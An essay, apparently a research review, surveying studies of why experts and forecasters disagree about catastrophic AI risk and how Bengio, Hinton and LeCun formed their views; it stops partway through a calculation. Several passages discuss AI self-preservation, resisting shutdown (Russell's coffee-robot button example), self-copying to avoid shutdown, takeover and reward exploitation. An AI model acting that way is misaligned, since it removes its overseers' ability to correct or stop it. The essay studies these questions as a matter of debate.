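Field found that people who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always turn off a misbehaving system. He calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who held the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

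Whether someone sees AI as a tool or an agent could affect how any argument about AI risk sounds to them. To a person who sees it as a tool, asking whether it will resist being shut down may seem like asking whether a spreadsheet will. This view looks like a prior attitude, and it could explain why very different passages produced such similar responses. But whether future systems will be more like tools or agents is also a factual question, and people can have good reasons for either answer.

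These worldviews are less distinct than Field's description suggests. He linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is low enough that many people could hold some beliefs from each group. Among the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both, although the statements belong to opposite views. The two answers are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it.

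### Does unfamiliarity cause skepticism?

Many of the experts did not know the terms AI safety researchers use. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field infers that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

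The correlation was only −0.23, however, so a small group could account for much of it. About 9% of the participants were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship on the subject. They know these terms because of their work, and they averaged 1.6 out of 5 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics. Those from the fellowship had presumably joined it because they were already concerned, so their concern probably led to much of their knowledge.

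The same doubt applies to larger samples. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it a lot gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are worried. When asked instead about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, both groups gave a median of 5%.

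Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between familiarity and people's estimates before the Harvard lecture. That may be because even the newcomers were already interested enough to attend a talk about extinction.

Most of Field's participants were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced systems would develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Many had apparently reached a similar conclusion without knowing the term.

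Gates's interviews offer a better test, because everyone heard the arguments. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, most newcomers should have accepted an argument once somebody explained it. About 57 of the researchers had never heard of AI alignment, and 30 of them, just over half, called the first argument valid, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who had heard of it. The newcomers who accepted the argument give Field's explanation some support. But unfamiliarity cannot explain why nearly half of the newcomers did not accept it even after a discussion, or why some people who already knew the subject rejected it.

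Field's own experiment is the most direct test of his explanation, since a random group of experts read a passage from Russell explaining the alignment problem. They did not become detectably more concerned than people who read the other passages. The experiment was too small for this to be strong evidence against his explanation, but it does not support the claim that reading the literature would persuade the skeptics. Field also attributes the lack of change to firmly held worldviews. If that is right, filling gaps in people's knowledge will not change their views much, so he cannot rely fully on both explanations.

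In Gates's interviews, 57% of computer-vision researchers did not accept the first argument, compared with 30% of those in reinforcement learning, where researchers train systems by rewarding them. The difference may be partly luck, since each group had only 19 people. It could also come from evidence, because reinforcement-learning researchers are more likely to have seen a system exploit a badly chosen reward, as the simulated racing boat in Gates's talk did when it circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. Or it could come from the climate of opinion in their field, because they are also more likely to work near someone who worries about alignment.

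Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments. This could mean that better researchers are better at recognizing good arguments, or that concern about AI had become respectable at those universities first. Gates examined dozens of such relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of them probably arose by chance.

If motivated reasoning were a major influence, people in industry might resist the arguments more than academics do, because their employers profit from AI more directly. Gates found no large difference between the two groups, and in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues both gave extinction a median probability of 5%. Field's industry participants were slightly more inclined to think catastrophic risks overstated, but there were fewer than 20 of them. These results are only weak evidence against motivated reasoning,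 because academics build careers on AI too, and people who are worried about it may avoid jobs in industry.

### Conversation or five minutes of reading?

Half of Gates's researchers reported a lasting effect, while Field could not detect any effect minutes after the reading. The obvious explanation is that conversation works better, because an interviewer can find out which premise a person doubts and respond to it. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories had the same advantage. A written passage may not address a reader's particular objection, for example that people could simply unplug the machine, and this may be why Field's passages failed.

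But as with Noah Wilson's pilot, the method may explain part of the difference. Gates asked people whether the interview had affected them, while Field compared their ratings before and after. If Gates had done the same, the average might have barely changed, especially if some people became more concerned and others less.

The two studies also sampled different groups of researchers. Gates interviewed people who had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, when many of them had never heard of AI alignment. Field surveyed people after ChatGPT had made AI risk a common topic, so his participants were more likely to have met the arguments already. Even in conversation, they might have been harder to persuade than Gates's interviewees.

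News about AI may also explain some of the lasting effects. In April and May 2022, after the interviews and before the follow-up email, Google released results from PaLM, a large language model, and DeepMind introduced Gato, a single system that could play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gates notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their predicted dates for an early form of general AI around the same time. Researchers who answered the email in July could easily have credited the interview with a change that was due more to PaLM and Gato.

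## Eight weeks of debate between skeptical and concerned forecasters

Gates's interviews and Field's reading passages were too short to work through every objection. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, paid 11 people who doubted that AI would destroy humanity and 11 who feared it might to examine their disagreement for eight weeks. The two groups disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

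The project followed the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts discussed threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The Institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, but the superforecasters and AI experts did not persuade each other much. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had to absorb them "in the middle of a dozen other questions".

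The follow-up concentrated on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, considered four hypotheses about why the disagreement had lasted:

1. The two sides had not engaged enough with each other's arguments, or did not understand them.
2. They expected different developments in AI by 2030.
3. They expected different developments in the longer run.
4. They disagreed about matters more basic than AI, such as what kinds of evidence to trust.

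They later published the study in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### What changed in eight weeks

Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts from the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each skeptic also had a video call with a concerned participant in which they summarized each other's views. Most skeptics also questioned outside experts, including one from DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

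| Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds. The skeptics did not clearly move in either direction. Their median rose but their average fell. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

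Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but the skeptics' arguments may have had little influence. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could have come from the debate. One gave no reason. The last had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, which does not suggest much movement toward skepticism.

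The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that was permanent but left billions of people alive would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary largely shared the concerned group's estimates for extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than the group did. The definition may have made some people look more skeptical than they were.

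The Institute had also chosen people who would be hard to persuade. The skeptics still put the probability of extinction below 1% after months of discussion in the tournament, and many of the concerned participants worked on AI risk. People new to the subject might have changed their forecasts much more.

Scholars who work with their opponents on other subjects seldom change sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run new studies together, while the 22 forecasters had little new evidence except the news.

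### Did they understand each other?

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants attributed all three points to the skeptics. The skeptics, in turn, could explain the concerned participants' arguments that alignment is a hard technical problem and that competition may make AI developers careless.

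Some concerned participants thought that humanity's *survival* would require many things to go right, but the skeptics' summaries of the concerned side's case did not mention this. The skeptics more often attributed to that side the argument that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if those are unlikely. That argument supports caution but doesn't justify a higher forecast. The skeptics may therefore have understood most of the other side's arguments but missed one that could have changed their forecasts.

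A harder test would have been to mix the skeptics' summaries with the concerned group's own statements and ask concerned participants to tell them apart. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. The evidence still answers Alexander's objection fairly well, since 80 hours is far more time than almost anyone spends on the subject.

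### How to score a crux

If the two sides understood each other, they may still have disagreed about what would happen in the next few years. To find out, the Institute and the participants collected about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change the participants' forecasts. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the probability of a yes by 2030 and the probability of catastrophe given a yes. The Institute then calculated each participant's forecast given a no, since the two conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current forecast.

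Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose forecast is 25%. She thinks a crux has a 20% chance of resolving yes. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

To score the crux, one asks how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty of a forecast *p* is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

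which equals 1 for a forecast of 50% and 0 for complete certainty. Her present forecast has an uncertainty of 0.81. A yes would reduce it to 0.34, while a no would increase it slightly, to 0.88, because 29.7% is closer to 50%. The weighted average is 0.77, so she expects the answer to remove about 0.04, or 5% of her uncertainty. A crystal ball that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

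Although this crux scores only 5%, it would move her forecast by 7.5 percentage points on average, a fifth as far as the crystal ball would. Its score is also comparable to those of the cruxes participants found. The best crux for the median concerned participant scored about 5%, and the best for the median skeptic about 10%.

An alarming event makes a poor crux if people think it will almost certainly not happen. The median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but the skeptics gave this a probability of only about 0.25%. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance that new evidence will ever raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% is enough to justify a forecast of 0.1%.

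### The best shared crux

A crux that matters to one person may not bring two people closer together, so the Institute also calculated how far each question would narrow the gap between every pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The question that would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

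Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast after a no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react, while a no would narrow it. With a compromise probability of 22% for a yes, the gap would shrink by about one point on average, or roughly 5%.

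The expected gap shrinks only because Yael thinks a yes is more likely than the compromise figure implies. If she and Blake agreed on the probability of a yes, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, since neither can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. A good shared crux is therefore a question on which the two sides make different predictions, so that one side will probably be surprised.

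Resolving even this question would leave about 95% of the disagreement, which counts against the idea that the two sides differ mainly about the next few years. But participants never said how they would respond to several surprises at once, which might change their forecasts much more than any single one. The skeptics as a group were also more open to changing their forecasts than Blake was. Their median forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found these abilities. This fits the argument-quality account, because such a finding would be evidence for premises that they had seen supported only by theory.

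However, people do not predict their own future opinions very reliably. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts within weeks because of the attention policymakers were giving AI. When they spent about ten minutes on the question about two deadly events, their median forecast, assuming the answer was yes, was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar version, it was 17%, lower than their initial forecast. Some of the cruxes may therefore be poor guides to what would change anyone's mind.

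Even forecasters on the same side sometimes interpreted the same event in opposite ways. Ten of the 22 forecasters said a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, and eight said it would make catastrophe less likely. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

### The next thousand years

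The two groups agreed on a premise that many people reject, that AI will probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. In Gates's interviews, expecting human-level AI looked like a prerequisite for concern. Both groups here held something close to that belief, but their estimates of AI risk still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

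The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before new systems came into wide use. They also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that required killing everyone.

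Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

| Median probability of a bad outcome from AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presented this as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe, and several skeptics described their forecasts as worryingly high. One said a 1% risk was "a high risk". But much of the agreement comes from counting outcomes milder than extinction. The median concerned participant still gave a 12% probability that AI would intentionally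 cause extinction by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.02%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, as many participants acknowledged.

### Long chains of reasoning

The skeptics often objected that the AI risk argument has too many steps. If extinction requires five things to happen, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is about 3%. Some concerned participants applied the same reasoning to survival. If survival requires five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of survival is about 33%. One of them called these styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

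Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is about which list describes the world. A skeptic may treat the steps as independent when one makes the next more likely, or overlook other routes to disaster. A concerned person may assume that every safeguard has to work when one would be enough. Carlsmith's version of the argument also assigns a probability to each step, so someone worried about AI can accept the skeptics' method and dispute their numbers.

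The skeptics also objected more generally that theories about complicated events usually turn out wrong. Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" and gave the fears about the Y2K computer bug as an example. Blake also quoted a researcher who had written that arguments about AI risk cannot be checked by observation or mathematics. Concerned participants answered that past cases are a poor guide to something unprecedented. One also denied that the argument was long, saying that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, that they are making progress, and that they do not know how to control what it would want.

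Distrusting theory can be reasonable. If clever people produce convincing theories of disaster about as often when there is no danger as when there is, another such theory is almost no evidence of danger (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Discounting it is a judgment about the reliability of a kind of evidence, like dismissing a publicist's warnings as uninformative. It would suggest motivated reasoning only if the skeptics applied that judgment selectively.

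The skeptics sometimes used theory themselves. Skeptics argued that AI trained on human data would probably acquire human values, and that the drawbacks of deception would outweigh its benefits for an AI system. Blake argued that violence is risky and that an AI would have easier ways to get what it wanted. These claims are no better tested than instrumental convergence. The skeptics may have meant only to show that theory could point either way, which would be consistent with distrusting it. To find out, researchers could give them equally speculative arguments for alarming and reassuring conclusions and see whether they rated the reassuring ones higher.

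### "Will my peers update?"

For both groups, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether three of five well-known alignment researchers would say that their p(doom) had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%.

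People might answer this way because they would adopt whatever view their colleagues came to hold, which would support the prior-attitudes account. They might also trust their colleagues to notice good evidence, since a large change in their colleagues' views by 2030 would probably mean that something important had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but they cannot tell from their data which is correct.

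An experiment could test why people change their minds when their peers do. Researchers could show everyone the new evidence, then tell half of them that it had changed their peers' minds. If people use their peers only as a sign that new evidence exists, being told this should make little difference. If it still moves them a great deal, they might be conforming, or they might trust their peers' judgment of the evidence more than their own. Having people answer in private could help distinguish the two, because privacy should weaken conformity but not trust.

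Neither group gave the other side's authorities as much weight as its own. Nine skeptics answered a question about how their forecast would change if alignment researchers became *less* worried, and seven said it would not change at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". These answers exaggerate the distrust, because a skeptic whose forecast is already 0.1% has little room to lower it. It would have been more revealing to ask how skeptics would respond if previously unworried AI researchers became alarmed.

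Two groups can stay divided even if their members reason well and place their trust reasonably. If each group listens mainly to people who share its way of thinking, a good argument from the other side has to persuade someone the group trusts before it can reach the rest. This is a climate of opinion on a small scale.

### Bias, or different starting points?

The participants knew one another's forecasts and still disagreed, but this doesn't mean that any of them was irrational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors cannot have different probabilities if those probabilities, and everyone's rationality, are common knowledge among them. A prior is the probability a person would give before seeing any of the evidence. The theorem does not apply to people who start with different priors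 or have reason to doubt each other's reasoning, and both were true of the participants.

Both sides formed their priors by generalizing from real history. Skeptics noted that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years and that large changes usually take a long time. Concerned participants noted that many large mammals died out when humans arrived on most continents, and they expected humans to fare no better beside something more intelligent. Bayes' rule can't determine which of these histories is the right starting point, because it only covers how to revise a prior once you have one.

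With priors this far apart, even perfect reasoners would take a long time to agree. Five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would bring the median skeptic from 0.1% to just under 20%, about where the concerned group finished. Nobody in the project offered that much new evidence, so the failure to converge is poor evidence of bias, although it doesn't rule it out. Personality may also affect which starting point seems natural. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that skeptics were better at meeting deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. With only 22 people, these observations are little more than anecdotes.

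The forecasters disagreed mainly about predictions and causes, not values, as did the podcast guests whose reasoning Koçak and colleagues sorted into premises. One skeptic even thought that a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for the same policies. But sorting a dispute into factual premises can make it look easier to settle than it is. Whether an advanced AI would want to remove humans is a factual question, but the cruxes suggest that little of what people learn by 2030 will settle it for both sides.

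The journalist Sigal Samuel went further in 2025, saying that people who claim AI will kill everyone are selling a worldview rather than making an argument. The project gives this charge some support. The two results that would reassure the concerned group most were a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, which would cut their median forecast to 2%, and a change of mind among alignment researchers. Experts chosen by the concerned group would judge the first, and the second depends on people who already share much of its outlook, so an outsider could fairly complain that the group was judging its own claims.

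Samuel's charge applies equally to the skeptics, though. The belief that the world changes slowly is as much a worldview as the belief that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones, and the skeptics' top crux was the opinion of other superforecasters. People with a worldview can also make testable claims. The concerned group put the chance that METR would find dangerous abilities at 25% and the skeptics put it at 1%, so the result will favor one side's forecast. The charge may explain why the arguments persuaded so few people, but it doesn't show that any premise is false.

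### How the forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), both groups had underestimated AI. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

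As a result, the experts deserve more trust about the speed of AI progress. This weakens the skeptics' assumption that change will be slow, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will have dangerous goals. Across the 38 questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much risk they saw by 2100. That isn't very surprising, because the questions also covered subjects such as the price of hydrogen, and being good at forecasting those doesn't necessarily make someone good at judging AI.

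Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Experts' ratings rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, if it arrives this century.

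Nine months of developments in AI apparently brought these groups closer together than eight weeks of argument had brought the 22 forecasters. This fits the skeptics' statement that demonstrations would move them more than theory. However, the panels had different people, and the question was about AI's importance, not its danger. A larger share of superforecasters (70%) than of experts (58%) expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, so people can come to expect much more from AI without fearing it more.

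The speed of AI progress affects how much risk people see. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Superforecasters who now expect faster progress should therefore have become more worried about catastrophe, unless they think speed has little effect on the risk. The Institute does not appear to have asked the original 22 participants again, so it is unclear whether the skeptics among them have become more worried.

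## Scientists who knew the arguments and changed their minds later

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped develop deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Both had heard arguments about AI risk years before they publicly endorsed them in 2023, so hearing them can't by itself explain why they changed their minds. Yann LeCun, a longtime colleague of both, knew the same arguments and saw the same progress in AI but remained unpersuaded.

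### Bengio

In an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), Bengio said he was not concerned by Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligent AI. He called such scenarios science fiction, incompatible with how researchers were building AI, and thought they might distract people from problems such as autonomous weapons and discrimination. He said human-level AI would not arrive in the next few years, but he wouldn't guess when it would.

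Bengio then read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of AI systems with badly chosen goals. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he recalled that he had understood the book's arguments intellectually but had not absorbed what they meant for his own career. At the time, he still thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would benefit from AI long before then. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

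His view had already shifted a little by late 2019, when he joined a public exchange on Facebook, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that people might or might not manage to give AI systems the right values, and that it was "not too early" to start thinking about the problem. So he took the premise about unintended goals seriously three years before ChatGPT but did not expect it to matter soon.

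When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then made visible progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had written in his papers would require ingredients that AI still lacked. As far as he could tell, developers had mainly added computing power and data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. That spring he signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

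By 2026 he was also citing evidence from experiments, saying on a World Economic Forum podcast that AI systems had goals that nobody had put in and that went against their instructions. The Singju Post describes him as moving from deep anxiety to a more optimistic effort to build systems that are safe by design.

### Hinton

Hinton had accepted part of the AI risk argument long before 2023. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him talking at the Royal Society with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had brought the argument to a wide audience. Hinton expected AI to arrive "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When the reporter asked whether people could control it, he answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He made almost the same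 point in May 2023, when Deseret News reported his change of heart.

In 2018 he told Ford that nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger threats than AI. He thought it would probably be between 10 and 100 years before an AI system could hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person, and saw only a very small chance of this happening before the end of the next decade.

What changed in 2023 was his view of how soon AI would overtake people. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than humans. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he gave three reasons:

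- Google's PaLM could explain why his jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding.
- ChatGPT had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, but seemed to have thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person.
- Identical copies of a model can learn from different data and then share what they have learned by copying their connection strengths, while people have to rely on sentences.

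The comparison with the brain is weaker than it sounds, because ChatGPT had also learned from far more text than anyone could read. Its knowledge may be due to the amount of data rather than to more efficient learning. The point about copying is stronger, but it didn't depend on any new system. Hinton already had most of the pieces of the argument in 2018, five years before it alarmed him, when he told Ford that one person cannot hand their connection strengths to another and that very advanced AI would involve communities of systems pooling what they learned.

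Hinton told PBS that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. By January 2024, when he lectured to a class at the University of Chicago, he seemed certain that things would go terribly wrong, according to The New Yorker (2024). He joked that he had timed his life perfectly because he would "die before the end".

### LeCun

LeCun has heard the case in person at least since a dinner where Musk told Mark Zuckerberg and others that AI was dangerous (The New York Times, 2018). In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans evolved that drive, they wrote, but AI systems did not evolve and need not have it.

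Russell replied on Facebook with a mathematical version of his coffee-fetching robot. If the robot has a button that disables anyone who might switch it off, its best strategy is to press the button. LeCun said he understood the argument and gave five reasons for rejecting its conclusion:

1. The robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards.
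3. They could correct bad behavior by adding to the machine's objective, much as education and laws correct people.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

He compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, which engineers could build but wouldn't. As an example of correction, he noted that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks. Russell thought this proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports both of them, because companies do make such mistakes and sometimes fix them, but Facebook's system could not resist being fixed.

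Most of LeCun's objections concern goals and safeguards, so a more capable chatbot gives him little reason to drop them. The argument-quality account therefore doesn't predict that ChatGPT would persuade him as it persuaded Bengio and Hinton, whose main doubt was about timing. But LeCun also wrote in 2019 that the debate was pointless until someone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous intelligence. In an interview with The Hub, he still maintained that nobody had invented what critics wanted to make safe, and compared their demand to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He may be right about what current systems lack, but it would be easier to tell whether he was responding to evidence if he had said in advance what would count as a hint.

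### Evidence, respectability or personal stakes?

Scientists who already knew the arguments may have changed their minds because new evidence about AI's capabilities made a premise more probable, because the subject became respectable, or because their personal stakes changed. Each explanation predicts a different order of events.

| Explanation | When people should change their minds | What happened |
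|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Soon after a system does something they had thought far off | Both date their change to the months after ChatGPT's release |
| Respectability | After colleagues they respect have spoken out | Both spoke out before most of their peers |
| Personal stakes | After a change in their job, family or reputation | Hinton resigned after changing his mind, and Bengio's grandchild was born about a year before ChatGPT |

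New evidence is the explanation that best fits when the two men changed their minds. Both said in their 2018 interviews that human-level AI was far away, so neither invented his earlier doubts in hindsight.

The subject's growing respectability explains less about why they changed their minds. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that the subject was gaining credibility and that many prominent researchers had signed an open letter on making AI beneficial, but Bengio still called the danger science fiction three years later. Hinton headed the list of signatories when hundreds of experts called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority in late May 2023, according to Fortune, so he lent the subject more respectability than he gained from it. Bengio's case is less clear. His concern was still growing when more than 1,000 people signed the March 2023 open letter, and their support may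 have made it easier for him to sign. He may also have taken their support as evidence, if he thought they had noticed something he had missed.

The respectability of concern about AI risk could affect what scientists say more than what they believe, and outsiders can tell when scientists' statements changed but not when their beliefs did. Hinton's resignation from Google may not be an example of this. Although he left so that he could speak freely, he answered "Not much, really" when PBS asked what he could now say that he could not have said a few months earlier.

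Bengio's personal stakes explain his delay in accepting the arguments better than they explain his change of mind. He writes that it is painful to think one's work may be destructive, and that people naturally look for reassuring arguments. This is motivated reasoning, but his career still depended on AI in early 2023, so the motive for dismissing the danger remained. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like someone to convince him that there is no need to worry. His grandchild was 20 months old in August 2023, so was born around December 2021. The child may have made him care more about the future, but cannot easily explain why he changed his mind a year later.

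Hinton was 75 and had less of a career to protect, which may have made an alarming conclusion easier to accept. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he left Google partly because of his age. But in 2015, while working at Google, Hinton had said openly that AI might be impossible to control. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, he admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His motives seem to have affected how he responded to the danger more than whether he recognized it.

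### Why their own explanations are weak evidence

Bengio and Hinton know what they were thinking about when they changed their minds, but they can't know what they would have thought in other circumstances. Bengio, for example, cannot tell from memory whether ChatGPT would have persuaded him if none of his colleagues had been worried. Scientists also have a reason to prefer an explanation based on evidence to one based on fashion or fear. Bengio's essay is somewhat more credible because much of it is unflattering to him, and he says that biases probably still affect his thinking.

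Scientists also simplify their earlier views when they recall them. In 2023 Bengio recalled thinking that existential concerns deserved attention but would matter only in the distant future. This matches what he wrote in 2019 but is milder than what he told Ford in 2018. The difference suggests that Russell's book, or something else around that time, changed his mind more than he remembers. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton said that he had "always kind of ignored" the existential threat, although he had discussed it with both Bostrom and Ford.

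Hinton also emphasizes different causes in different interviews. He told the Spectator about PaLM and the joke, while RNZ (2024) reports that he changed his mind in early 2023 while trying to make AI more energy-efficient. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that he grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. These accounts are compatible, but they don't show which experience mattered most or whether any of them was necessary.

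Old interviews can correct a person's memory of what they believed, but not of why they believed it. Bengio and Hinton are also well known partly because they changed their minds, while researchers who used ChatGPT and felt no more worried had little reason to write about it. Surveys that follow many researchers over time avoid this problem.

### If you can see it coming

Even if new AI systems did change these scientists' minds, the scientists might have been able to foresee the change. Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that people who expect to see impressive AI and be frightened by it should already be worried.

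Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6 in Carlsmith's example, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Since one or the other must happen, their probability today should be the weighted average of the two, as with the forecasters' cruxes:

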